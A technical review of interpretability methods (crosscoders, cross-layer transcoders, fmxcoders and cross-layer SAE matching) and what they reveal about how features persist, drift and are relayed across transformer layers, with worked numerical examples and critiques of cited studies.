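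Dilution can't explain why many latents also build up gradually before they peak. One possibility is cross-layer superposition, in which several layers compute a feature jointly and each writes part of it. This could easily happen when a model has more layers than a computation has steps, because two neighbouring layers can then work almost in parallel, like two halves of one wider layer. Alternatively, one layer might compute the whole feature and the next amplify it. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the decoder lengths fit both accounts, and that telling them apart would probably require tracing the circuits involved.

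The lengths may also exaggerate how many layers a latent depends on, since *fmxcoders* (2026) finds that standard crosscoder latents depend on about two layers on average despite evenly spread lengths.

Lindsey and colleagues also trained one crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size, so each latent had a profile of 30 decoder lengths, one per layer. They then approximated each profile as a mixture of four common ones. One common profile covers the early layers of all three models, and another covers the late layers. The other two cover the middle layers, one for the smallest model and one for the two larger models. Features thus seem to cluster into early, middle and late groups, with the middle group changing most with scale. The researchers chose the number of profiles, so the number of groups isn't a finding.

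### How directions drift

The same decoder vectors show whether a feature's direction changes. Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the range with three types of latent:

- **Drifting:** the direction changes over about the same number of layers as the decoder length takes to fade.
- **Stable:** the direction stays much the same wherever the latent has appreciable length.
- **Persistent but fast-changing:** the latent stays strong throughout the model, but its direction changes rapidly from layer to layer.

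A multi-layer SAE could follow stable latents well. It could also capture most of a drifting latent's activity, because the latent has largely faded by the time its direction has moved far. It would miss latents that persist while their direction changes quickly.

The three examples were hand-picked, so Lindsey and colleagues also show 36 random latents. Most of their directions are much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they still drift substantially, even over layers where the latent remains strong, and the amount of drift varies a lot between latents. The researchers conclude that the residual connections do not simply carry these features forward unchanged.

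That conclusion seems right, but drift in a decoder vector doesn't necessarily mean that the original direction is gone. Suppose the stream represents French text with a vector v, and layer 9 adds a perpendicular vector w of the same length whenever v is present. The latent's best decoder vector at layer 9 is then v + w, which has a cosine of 0.71 with v. The decoder vector has turned 45 degrees, but v is still in the stream, and a later layer could read it exactly as before.

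This explanation works less well for large changes. For addition alone to reduce the cosine to 0.1, the new vectors would have to be about ten times as long as v. When a strong latent's direction becomes nearly perpendicular to its earlier one, later layers have either removed most of the original vector or added a much longer one. Researchers can't tell which from the decoder vectors, but they could check by measuring whether the stream's component along v still predicts the feature at later layers.

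A monitoring detector built at layer 6 may still work at layer 12 if the original vector remains in the residual stream after later layers add to it, but not if the model has moved the feature to a different direction.

### Restricting which layers a latent can use

If most features lasted about four layers, for example, a latent would gain little from access to more. Lindsey and colleagues tested this with a windowed crosscoder, in which each latent can read and reconstruct only K neighbouring layers. K = 1 is equivalent to separate SAEs, and K = 18 is the full crosscoder. They hoped to find a window that kept most of the full crosscoder's benefit with less compute.

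The loss changed fairly steadily as the window size K increased, with no obvious point where the benefit levelled off, and a windowed crosscoder did about as well as a smaller full crosscoder that used the same compute. This agrees with the decoder lengths, which show that some latents cover a few layers and others cover most of the model. These results are evidence against a typical span for features, at least in this model.

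In another variant, the weakly causal crosscoder, each latent reads from a single layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones, so it never uses later layers to reconstruct earlier ones. For a given amount of compute, it did slightly worse than separate SAEs and slightly better than the full crosscoder. But it needed three to four times as many latents as the full crosscoder to do equally well.

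The weakly causal crosscoder may need more latents for several reasons. A latent that reads one layer gets a noisier signal than one that combines all 18. If a feature builds up gradually, the weakly causal crosscoder has to detect it while it is still weak, or use a second latent for the earlier layers. Part of the full crosscoder's advantage may also come from using information from later layers to reconstruct earlier ones, as in the "Washington" example. To that extent, the acausal results would overstate how early features appear.

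### What an MLP does to a feature

Layer-by-layer drift must come from what the attention and MLP sublayers write. Lindsey and colleagues examined the MLP's part with a crosscoder that covers only the stream just before an MLP and the output the MLP adds to it. The crosscoder's latents read only the stream before the MLP but help reconstruct both.

Comparing each latent's decoder lengths in the two places revealed three clear groups: latents that appear only in the stream before the MLP, only in the MLP's output, or in both. The output-only latents represent features that the MLP has newly computed. One responds to words that indicate uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs are latents for those individual words in particular contexts.

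The latents found only before the MLP may still be present after it, since a feature stays in the residual stream if the MLP writes nothing related to it. They are therefore candidates for passive relay, at least across one sublayer.

The latents in both places are the most informative about drift. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two directions of each latent that had between 30 and 70% of its decoder length in the MLP output. The directions were positively related on average, but the relation was fairly weak and varied widely between latents. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLPs relay many features without changing them nonlinearly, but write them along a different axis.

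This could produce the observed drift in small steps. If a feature has a vector of length 5 in the stream and the MLP adds a perpendicular vector of length 2.5, the combined vector is about 27 degrees from the original, a cosine of 0.89. If four successive MLPs each add a vector half the current length in a new perpendicular direction, the cosine falls to 0.64. The combined vector also gets longer, so the feature strengthens as it drifts. If the MLP were erasing the feature, it would instead add a vector pointing opposite to the one in the stream. The positive average suggests that erasure isn't the usual case, though the variation is wide enough that it may happen to some features.

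Later work supports the idea that MLPs relay some features purely linearly. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that reads an MLP's input and predicts its output. In *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of interpretability tools for Google's Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) gave transcoders a direct linear path from the MLP's input to its predicted output, to capture features that the MLP carries across linearly, for instance by rotating them. These transcoders achieved a better balance between accuracy and sparsity. So part of the MLP's output is a linear function of its input, as relaying would require. But that linear part could also include scaling, cancellation or mixtures of many features, so the improvement doesn't show that rotation is common.

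### Cross-layer transcoders

Most of the later work on latents that span layers uses the cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. A CLT latent reads the stream at one layer and helps to predict the output of the MLP at that layer and every later one. If z_k lists the activations of the latents that read layer k, the predicted MLP output at layer l is

ŷ_l = Σ_(k≤l) D_(k→l) z_k

where D_(k→l) is the decoder from layer k's latents to layer l's MLP output. The equation resembles the crosscoder's, but a latent that writes to many layers means something different here. Suppose the MLP at layer 3 writes a feature to the stream and no later layer touches it. In a crosscoder trained on the stream, its latent would have decoder vectors at layer 3 and every later layer. In a CLT, it would need only one, because only one MLP wrote anything. A CLT latent with many output layers is therefore a sign that later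 MLPs keep amplifying the feature, rotating it or responding to it. It isn't a measure of how long the feature passively survives.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained CLTs on an 18-layer model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some latents write mainly to one or a few layers, others write strongly all the way to the last layer, and most are in between. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model, with 10 million latents, left about 11.5% of the MLP outputs unexplained, and the largest for Haiku left 21.7%.

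One of their examples shows how a feature can persist through repeated amplification. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately on each layer produce a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaces this chain with latents at layer 1 that write directly to the later layers. For an analogy prompt about capitals, the average path from input to output falls from 3.7 steps with separate transcoders to 2.3 with a CLT.

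The shorter description may leave out real computation. In the separate transcoders, the Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and the two kinds then reinforce each other over several layers. None of this appears in the CLT. Ameisen and colleagues note that if the model works this way, the CLT is unfaithful to its mechanism. The Copenhagen feature would still keep firing across layers, but only with continual support from other features, and the CLT would make it look as if it were fully determined at layer 1.

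*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows a related problem in a small model that computes a Boolean function and whose true circuit is known. A CLT can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations. If feature A produces B, and B then produces C, the CLT may have A's latent write both B and C. Its predictions are correct, but a reader would wrongly conclude that C comes directly from A and might mistake a newly computed feature for the continuation of an old one.

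The way CLTs enforce sparsity contributes to this. Ameisen and colleagues base their penalty on the norm of a latent's concatenated decoder vectors, so writing to extra layers adds relatively little to the penalty. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by limiting only the number of active latents, so an active latent can write to more later layers without counting again toward the limit. It allows 360 active latents per token across the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, divided among the layers in whatever way works best.

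The resulting allocation was very uneven. Most layers from 10 to 22 had 12 to 14 active latents of their own, while layer 36 had an average of 0.9. Early layers also had more than their reconstruction difficulty would suggest, with 13.8 at layer 3. Zhuo and colleagues explain that early latents can write to every later layer with little extra penalty, so they partly reconstruct the last layers too. The last nine layers were still reconstructed less accurately than with ten latents per layer, by up to 2.2 percentage points of variance. Still, much of what late MLPs write can be predicted from latents that read much earlier layers. A CLT tends to obscure whether those late outputs are the same features as the earlier ones or new features derived from them.

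In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured how much latents write to later layers in two openly available CLTs, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B. For each latent, they divided the squared decoder length at later layers by the total over all layers it can write to. The resulting score is 0 if the latent writes only to the layer it reads, and near 1 if it writes almost entirely to later layers.

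Most CLT latents scored above 0.8, which means they do most of their writing after the layer they read. The score doesn't measure how many layers they reach. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so a latent at layer 0 that wrote equally to all of them would score 25/26, or 0.96. A latent at layer 18 that wrote equally to the eight layers available to it would score 7/8, or 0.88. But a latent that wrote almost everything to the very next layer would also score close to 1.

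The exceptions in late layers are CLT latents that closely match a single neuron in the model's own MLP. Many of these latents score around 0.5. A neuron writes only to its own layer, so for these latents about half of the squared decoder length describes what later MLPs do on the same tokens. Those MLPs may be reinforcing the neuron's output or computing something from it.

*Gemma Scope 2* offers more direct, though informal, evidence that similar latents recur across layers. It includes weakly causal crosscoders for all five sizes of Gemma 3, each covering four layers at about 25, 50, 65 and 85% of the model's depth. To save training time, McDougall and colleagues initialized their multi-layer models with latents from SAEs trained on single layers. When they simply combined latents from different layers, they kept selecting several that represented roughly the same concept.

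They solved this by working from the earliest layer upwards. For each latent they selected, they excluded its best match in each later SAE, using the dot product between the early latent's decoder vector and the later latent's encoder vector. This dot product measures how strongly the vector written by the first latent would activate the second, so it can detect a match even if their decoder directions differ. The need for this step suggests that duplicates were common enough to waste a noticeable part of the dictionary. But McDougall and colleagues still list as open questions whether persistent features can be matched across adjacent layers and how multi-layer models could help.

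## Whether crosscoder latents depend on many layers

A crosscoder latent's decoder lengths show which layers it helps reconstruct, but not which layers its activation depends on. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately. A typical latent's decoder lengths were nearly even across eight layers, but its activation depended on only about two. They concluded that standard crosscoders largely fail to find cross-layer features. However, this gap is stronger evidence about crosscoder encoders than about how long features persist in the model.

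### Two measures of spread

Both measures add up a quantity over all layers and divide by its largest value at any one layer:

norm coherence = Σ_l |d_l| / max_l |d_l|

functional coherence = Σ_l S_l / max_l S_l

Here d_l is the latent's decoder vector at layer l. S_l is the latent's sensitivity to layer l, the average relative change in its activation z when the crosscoder receives zeros instead of that layer's stream vector:

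S_l = E[ |z(x) − z(x with layer l zeroed)| / (z(x) + ε) ]

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Only the crosscoder's input changes, and the language model runs as usual.

With eight layers, both measures range from 1 to 8. A latent whose decoder vectors have the same length at all eight layers has a norm coherence of 8. Suppose zeroing layer 5 changes this latent's activation by 80%, and zeroing any one of the other seven layers changes it by 10%. The sensitivities sum to 1.5, and dividing by the largest, 0.8, gives a functional coherence of about 1.9. A latent that relies equally on two layers and ignores the other six would score 2, so a score near 2 doesn't mean that exactly two layers matter.

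Some details of the calculation could distort the scores. Zeroing a layer removes both its average vector, which is the same for every token, and anything specific to the current token. The activation can therefore change even if the layer gives the encoder no information about the feature. Substituting the layer's average vector would be a cleaner test. As written, the formula also includes tokens on which the latent is inactive. If zeroing a layer activates the latent on one of these tokens, the change is divided by 10⁻⁸ and dominates the average. The discussion below assumes that the average covers only tokens on which the latent is active.

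### The gap in Pythia-410M

Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. Each crosscoder had 16,384 latents and covered eight consecutive layers from the middle of the model. For example, the Pythia crosscoders covered layers 8 to 15 of 24. All the crosscoders used BatchTopK, a variant of Top-k that keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, and kept an average of 64 per token.

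In Pythia-410M, the average norm coherence was above 7, while the average functional coherence was about 2. Demou and colleagues attribute this gap to two properties of the standard design. A latent's weights at different layers are separate, untied parameters, and the training loss doesn't penalise a latent for relying on a single layer.

### Factorized weights and masked layers

Their remedy, the factorized masked crosscoder or fmxcoder, changes both. The encoder weights of a crosscoder form a three-dimensional block of numbers, indexed by stream dimension j, latent i and layer l. A standard crosscoder learns every entry independently. The fmxcoder calculates each entry from three smaller matrices:

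E_(j,i,l) = trace(A_j B_i C_l)

A_j is the matrix for stream dimension j, B_i for latent i and C_l for layer l. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries of their product. The decoder has the same form, with its own matrices. All latents share C_l, so a training step that improves one latent's use of layer 12 also changes how the other latents use that layer.

In the main experiments, each latent keeps about as many parameters as in the standard encoder, so this doesn't compress the crosscoder. For Pythia-410M, B_i has 302 × 27 = 8,154 entries, compared with 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 weights for a latent in the standard encoder. The main effect is probably to couple the latents during training.

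The other change is random masking. For each token, each layer's input to the encoder has a 5% chance of being replaced with zeros, but the fmxcoder must still reconstruct the original vectors at all eight layers. About a third of tokens have at least one layer masked.

Masking favours latents that read several layers. Suppose a latent's correct activation is 1. If it reads a single layer, it loses its whole signal 5% of the time, for an average squared error of 0.05. If it reads all eight layers equally, each masked layer removes only an eighth of its activation, and the average squared error is about 0.008. Reading several layers helps only if the other layers contain information about the feature.

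Factorization alone left functional coherence at about 2, and masking a standard crosscoder didn't raise it either, but combining the two roughly doubled it. Demou and colleagues suggest that masking adjusts weights only at layers a latent already uses, whereas shared factors spread each update across layers. The activation rule may contribute to this limit on masking, because a latent becomes inactive when masking removes the only layer it reads, and an inactive latent provides no training signal for reading another layer.

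The table gives the mean squared reconstruction error followed by the average probing score. For the probing score, Demou and colleagues picked the single latent that best separated the classes in a task, such as news topics, and calculated its F1 as a percentage. They averaged this over six sets of tasks.

| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Factorized | Factorized and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
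| GPT-2 Small | 0.53 / 65.7 | 0.64 / 67.6 | 0.32 / 78.3 | 0.33 / 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.03 / 65.0 | 0.05 / 47.4 | 0.03 / 74.3 | 0.03 / 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.22 / 64.6 | 0.31 / 47.0 | 0.22 / 78.4 | 0.23 / 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.58 / 64.8 | 3.29 / 51.2 | 2.03 / 81.9 | 2.07 / 73.0 |

The full method beats the standard crosscoder on both measures in every model. But the gains come from factorization, which doesn't raise functional coherence. Masking does, but adding it lowers the probing score by 5 to 9 points. If anything, these results suggest that latents become less useful when they read more layers.

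Demou and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini to classify latents from their strongest tokens. It classified 1,195 to 3,319 latents per model as clearly semantic with the full method, against 128 to 405 in standard crosscoders. Their highest-scoring examples are concept detectors, but they compared only the masked version with standard crosscoders, so the results don't separate the effects of masking and factorization.

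The standard crosscoder is also a weak baseline. It reconstructs activations less accurately than separate SAEs in all four models and does worse on probing in three. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* notes that training cross-layer crosscoders was quite sensitive to the initial length of the decoder vectors, so better settings might have helped. But poor training can't fully explain the low functional coherence, because the factorized crosscoder without masking performs well and also has a functional coherence of about 2.

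### What the encoder reads and what the model contains

A latent that depends on few layers may still represent a feature that is present at many. If a feature is identical at all eight layers, the encoder can read it from one and ignore the rest. The latent's functional coherence is then 1, even though the feature persists across all eight layers. This argument is based on how encoders work, and Demou and colleagues didn't test it.

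When layers passively carry a feature forward, a crosscoder latent is more likely to depend on only one of them. Suppose that reading layer 8 along the feature's direction gives s + n, where s is the feature's strength and n is interference from other features. Layer 9 carries this sum forward and adds unrelated interference m, so the same reading there gives s + n + m. An encoder that already has the layer 8 reading gets no more information about s from layer 9, because only m is new. It therefore does best by reading only the earliest layer that contains the whole feature. Real encoders can do better by using other directions to estimate the interference, but in this simple case a faithfully carried feature gets the lowest possible score for dependence on many layers.

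A high score is more likely when layers hold different evidence about the feature, for instance because several layers each write part of it. Functional coherence therefore comes closer to measuring how many layers give the encoder separate evidence than how many contain the feature.

The same point holds for the weakly causal crosscoder, without any assumptions about interference. Each of its latents reads only one layer, so zeroing any other layer can't change the encoder's output, and functional coherence is 1 regardless of how many layers the feature persists across. Lindsey and colleagues chose this structure partly because a single latent could then represent a persistent feature at every later layer.

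Neuroscientists have dealt with the same problem in brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish forward models, which express the recorded data in terms of hidden signals, from backward models, which extract those signals from the data. Forward weights show which channels contain a signal. Backward weights also depend on the noise, because an extractor may need a channel only to cancel interference. Their simplest example has two channels:

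x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Here s is the signal and d is a distractor, such as a heartbeat. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers s exactly. This extractor gives both channels equally large weights, although x₂ contains none of the signal. Conversely, an extractor with only a few nonzero weights can recover a signal that is present in many channels.

A crosscoder's encoder is a backward model and its decoder is a forward model. Zeroing a layer tests the encoder, so the result has the same weakness as backward weights: it can be large for a layer where the feature is absent. Suppose a latent detects what layer 9 has just written by subtracting layer 8's value, 3, from layer 9's value, 4, which gives an activation of 1. Zeroing layer 8 raises the activation to 4, a relative change of 3. Zeroing layer 9 makes the sum negative, so ReLU sets the activation to 0, a relative change of 1. The latent therefore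 looks three times as sensitive to layer 8, where the feature is absent, as to layer 9, where it is present.

So functional coherence can miss layers where the feature is present and count layers where it isn't. The decoder is a better guide to where a feature is present, as long as the lengths of its vectors are reliable, although Demou and colleagues regard it as the misleading part.

In some clear cases, a property is present in many layers but can be read from just one. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trains linear probes to predict a model's preferences. From layer 26 onwards, a probe trained at any one layer predicts well at the others, and probe directions from layers 29 to 59 have pairwise cosine similarities of at least 0.5. A crosscoder would gain little by reading this property from all of those layers. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) similarly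 finds that grammatical inflection stays easy to decode throughout the models it covers, whereas word identity becomes harder to decode in later layers. The inflection result shows only that the information persists, because a linear probe could succeed at every layer while using a different direction each time.

### How reliable the even decoder lengths are

The even decoder lengths in these crosscoders are weaker evidence of persistence than the 2024 profiles. Lindsey and colleagues obtained those profiles with a penalty on decoder length, whereas Demou and colleagues used BatchTopK without such a penalty and didn't normalise the decoder vectors.

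Decoder vectors could also have similar lengths across layers because each crosscoder starts with random weights of equal variance at every layer. In Pythia-410M a decoder vector has 1,024 entries, so these random lengths differ by only a few percent, and a latent that had learned nothing would have a norm coherence of about 7.8. Training does change the lengths, because an unsuitable decoder vector adds error whenever the latent fires. But a latent that rarely fires may keep decoder vectors close to their starting lengths, since no penalty shrinks them. Interpreting an average above 7 therefore requires comparing it with the value at the start of training and calculating it separately for latents that fire often.

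However, removing the penalty can also prevent artefacts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, with one decoder vector per model instead of one per layer. With the 2024 penalty, many latents had a decoder vector of near-zero length for the base model and so seemed to belong only to the chat model. Most of these were artefacts. In some cases the penalty had removed a weak but real contribution, and in others the base model's version was spread over different latents. Using BatchTopK instead of the penalty largely avoided both problems.

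The same could happen across layers, in which case the 2024 profiles would understate how far some features extend. But the improvement may not fully apply to the fmxcoder experiments. Minder and colleagues multiplied each activation by the latent's total decoder length before choosing which ones to keep, so decoder length affected which latents stayed active. Demou and colleagues describe no such step. Neither study establishes which decoder lengths are reliable across layers.

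### What masking shows about redundancy

Masking provides better evidence of shared information than the decoder lengths do. The language model's activations are fixed before crosscoder training begins, so if a latent learns to stay active when one layer is masked, the other layers must already contain something that predicts it.

In Pythia-410M, raising the masking probability from 0 to 10% increased functional coherence from about 2 to about 4, while reconstruction error rose by only about 5%. An encoder can therefore draw on about twice as many layers with little loss of accuracy. This suggests that the original encoders used few layers mainly because training did not reward using more, rather than because the other layers lacked the information.

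The average can rise because existing latents draw on more layers, or because the dictionary replaces latents for short-lived features with latents for long-lived ones, so a higher average doesn't show that every feature is redundant. Demou and colleagues say that stronger masking suppresses localized features, so the second effect probably contributes. Probing scores also fell by up to 14 points as masking increased, which suggests that the dictionary lost something useful.

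Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, has a similar drawback. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) finds that it reduces the effective number of features by up to half in small networks trained on a parity task. The paper proposes that each feature has to occupy several units to survive, which leaves room for fewer features. Dropout changes the network's own representation, whereas layer masking can change only the crosscoder's dictionary. But a masked crosscoder also has a fixed number of latents, and it may similarly learn redundant features at the expense of others. The number of persistent latents in a masked dictionary is therefore a poor estimate of how common persistence is in the model.

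A latent may also stay active after masking because the remaining layers contain information correlated with the feature, not the feature itself. Suppose a latent represents the grammatical subject of a sentence, which the model computes at layer 12. If that layer is masked, the word's identity at layer 8 might still activate the latent, since some words are usually subjects, even though the feature isn't present at layer 8.

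Evidence that doesn't involve crosscoders also points to substantial redundancy between layers. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used only a matrix and an offset to predict the stream at later layers from earlier ones in Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B. These predictions explained a large fraction of the variance, though in Gemma they explained less as the layers grew further apart. The researchers then trained each later layer's SAE only on what the prediction had missed.

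The resulting decoder directions were less similar to one another. When Poduval and colleagues replaced several layers of Gemma 2 9B with reconstructions in a single pass, prediction loss rose by 0.74 to 1.09, about half the rise of 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary SAEs. Ordinary SAEs thus seem to use capacity on content that is predictable from earlier layers. But a matrix can rotate features, so this is evidence that information persists, not that directions do. A few large components could also account for much of the variance.

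### Limits and a more direct test

Demou and colleagues note that they tested their method on eight middle layers, not a model's full depth, and that frontier models have many more layers. An eight-layer window can't distinguish a feature that lasts eight layers from one that lasts thirty. They used one dictionary size and one sparsity rule, and most of their results come from a single training run per variant. They offer no way to choose the masking probability when the later task is unknown. They also warn that GPT-4o-mini isn't always reliable at separating meaning from surface patterns.

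A more direct test of persistence would keep the trained latents and train a new linear probe at each layer to predict, from that layer alone, when each latent fires. If the layer 15 probe is as accurate as the layer 8 probe, the information is still there, even if the original encoder never used layer 15. To check the direction as well, researchers could adapt a method that Minder and colleagues used to compare models. They would take the latent's decoder vector at layer 8, scale it by the latent's activation on each token, and find the multiple that best fits the residual stream at layer 15. Dividing this by the best multiple at layer 8 gives a ratio near 1 if the vector is still present at full strength, and near 0 if it is gone. If the probes were accurate but the ratio was near 0, that would indicate that the information had persisted but its direction had changed.

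## Matching separately trained dictionaries by their weights

Research groups have published ordinary SAEs, one per layer, for several open models. Researchers can use them to look for persistent features by pairing each latent at one layer with its closest counterpart at another. Comparing only the SAEs' weights takes the least compute, because it doesn't require running the language model on any text.

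### One-to-one matching

An SAE's latents come in an arbitrary order. Even if two SAEs learned exactly the same dictionary, latent 12 in one could be latent 9,041 in the other. SAE Match, which Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) introduced in *Mechanistic Permutability*, treats two layers as if they differed mainly in this way. It looks for the pairing π that brings their weights closest together:

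minimise Σ_i |d_i(A) − d_π(i)(B)|²

Here d_i(A) is the decoder direction of latent i at layer A, and π matches the latents at the two layers one to one. Each squared difference expands to the two vectors' squared lengths minus twice their dot product. Every pairing contains the same vectors, so the squared lengths have the same total. Minimising the error therefore means maximising the sum of the dot products, a standard assignment problem that existing algorithms solve exactly. The full method also compares the encoder weights and offsets. Between layers 19 and 20 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, the decoder alone worked about as well as the full method, while the encoder alone did poorly.

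The Gemma SAEs also have a learned threshold θ for each latent, and the latent stays at zero until its input exceeds θ. These thresholds grow with depth, roughly as the norm of the residual stream does. Balagansky and colleagues "fold" them into the weights by multiplying each decoder direction by θ and dividing the encoder weights by θ. The SAE's output doesn't change, but the decoder vectors now have different lengths. Two latents with a cosine of 0.9 and thresholds of 4 and 5 contribute 0.9 to the sum of dot products before folding and 18 after.

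Folding improved the matches in their tests, but probably not by correcting for the growing norm. Doubling every threshold at one layer would double every decoder dot product and leave the best decoder pairing unchanged. Folding can affect that pairing only by giving more weight to latents whose thresholds are high for their layer. It also shrinks the encoder's error and enlarges the decoder's, so the full method relies more on the decoder, which gives better matches. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) later found that folding made almost no difference to the pairing unless the encoder's offsets were included.

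### Nearest neighbours

Laptev and colleagues match each latent to the latent at the other layer whose decoder vector has the highest cosine similarity to its own. Unlike one-to-one matching, this allows several latents to share a partner.

The nearest-neighbour and one-to-one rules give different results when one dictionary splits a feature more finely than the other. Suppose layer 9 has one latent for French text, and layer 10 has four narrower ones with almost the same direction. Matching backwards from layer 10, the nearest-neighbour rule links all four to the general latent. A one-to-one rule can link only one of them to it, and must pair the other three with different latents, however poor the fit. Laptev and colleagues found that, between layers 14 and 15 of Gemma 2 2B, cosine matching predicted the later layer's stream better than any one-to-one pairing they tried.

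The two rules often agree, however. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared them on SAEs trained on the same layer. The sets of latents that each rule matched well were nearly identical, with an overlap of 0.978 out of 1. The rules may disagree more between layers, where there is more reason to expect the dictionaries to differ.

Laptev and colleagues also match each latent to latents from SAEs trained on the outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers just before it. If a latent closely resembles one in the previous layer's stream but none in the sublayer outputs, the stream probably carried the feature forward. If it resembles only an MLP latent, the MLP probably wrote it at that layer. A strong resemblance to both a previous-layer latent and an MLP latent suggests that the MLP processed a feature that was already there. Comparing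 weights can therefore suggest which features were passively relayed, but checking this takes an intervention.

### Ratings of matched latents in Gemma 2 2B

Balagansky and colleagues tested whether matched latents mean the same thing by comparing their descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public site. GPT-4o had written each description from the text that activates the latent. The researchers followed 100 latents across 16 layers and had GPT-4o mini rate each matched pair of descriptions as 1 (different meanings), 2 (possibly similar meanings) or 3 (the same meaning).

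Almost no pairs in the early layers were rated the same, but the share began to rise after layer 10. Pairs with a smaller weight error were more likely to be rated the same, which supports using weights to infer meaning, at least in the layers where the method works.

They then matched latents from layers 10, 12 and 20 to every later layer. The average rating declined gradually with distance. They judged the similarity to be still significant after about five layers, but because the decline was gradual, this isn't a sharp limit. Gemma 2 2B's last layer is layer 25, so latents from layer 20 could be matched to only five later layers.

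The average also doesn't show how individual features behave. An average of 2 could mean that every pair is possibly similar, or that half the pairs are the same and half have nothing in common. Features would gradually change meaning in the first case, while in the second some would persist unchanged and others would disappear.

### Why the early layers fail

Balagansky and colleagues mainly blame unequal sparsity for the poor results in early layers. The SAEs with published descriptions activate an average of 102, 108, 141, 59 and 125 latents per token at layers 0 to 4. With a one-to-one pairing, if 141 latents are active at layer 2 and only 59 at layer 3, at least 82 of the 141 have an inactive partner. When the researchers skipped a layer of the model and used the matched latents to predict the next layer's stream, the predictions were much better with SAEs of more similar sparsity.

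But something else must be wrong at layers 5 to 9. The average number of active latents stays between 68 and 83 from layer 5 to layer 24, yet almost no pairs are rated the same until around layer 10.

Balagansky and colleagues suggest that early latents may respond to several unrelated things, which would make them hard to describe. Their measure of how often matched latents fire together fits this, since it was low in the early layers but didn't fall to zero as the ratings did. Some of these pairs may therefore be real matches with bad descriptions. The model may also replace its features faster at these depths, and the ratings can't distinguish between the two explanations.

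### How far to trust the descriptions

Such descriptions can be misleading. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, searched the published SAEs for the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and found more than 150 latents whose descriptions mention coffee. Three of them, at layers 6, 19 and 29, have the same description, "references to coffee", but they fire on different parts of a text about coffee, and amplifying them changes the model's output in different ways. The one at layer 29 responds to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin".

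A language model that saw only the descriptions would presumably rate these three latents as the same. It could also make the opposite mistake and rate similar latents as different. At layer 18, five latents have different coffee-related descriptions, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to fit each description and expected each latent to respond most strongly to its own terms. They found no such pattern, so the differences in wording were a poor guide to what the latents detect.

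These selected examples don't give an error rate for descriptions in general, but they show that vague descriptions can make unrelated latents look alike and overly specific ones can make similar latents look different. The five-layer figure could therefore be too high or too low. The decline with distance is more trustworthy than the ratings, because bad descriptions alone wouldn't obviously cause it across layers that are described equally well.

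### Chance matches and forced partners

The cosine between two decoder directions doesn't depend on anyone's description, but it needs a baseline. Gemma 2 2B's stream has 2,304 dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in that space averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√2304, or about 0.021. A dictionary of 16,384 latents offers 16,384 chances to find a good match, and the largest of N random values is roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean:

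best cosine ≈ √(2 ln 16,384) / √2,304 ≈ 4.4 / 48 ≈ 0.09

The formula gives a slight overestimate, but the best match for a random direction clearly has a cosine below 0.1. Many studies use a threshold of 0.7, which is far higher than random directions would produce.

Directions in real dictionaries, though, tend to crowd together more than random ones. In the multi-layer SAE for Pythia-1.4b, the average latent had a cosine of 0.18 with its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary, while the same formula gives about 0.11 for random directions. So a cosine of 0.2 between layers could just reflect the overall shape of the residual stream's activations. A better baseline would match latents to a dictionary that shares this shape but not the stream's features.

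A threshold is especially important for one-to-one matching, which always returns a partner, even a poor one. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that such a match can be weak evidence that two features correspond. They trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of data and matched each one to a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights.

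| Training tokens | Both matchings choose the same partner | Same partner, and both cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

With 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder weights gave the same partner for two thirds of the latents, but only about one in 45 was a close match. In one pair from another type of SAE, with a moderate similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, one latent responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code. Getting the same match from both sets of weights is therefore not enough to show that two latents represent the same feature.

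Shared starting weights may produce some of this agreement. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matched features have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same random weights.

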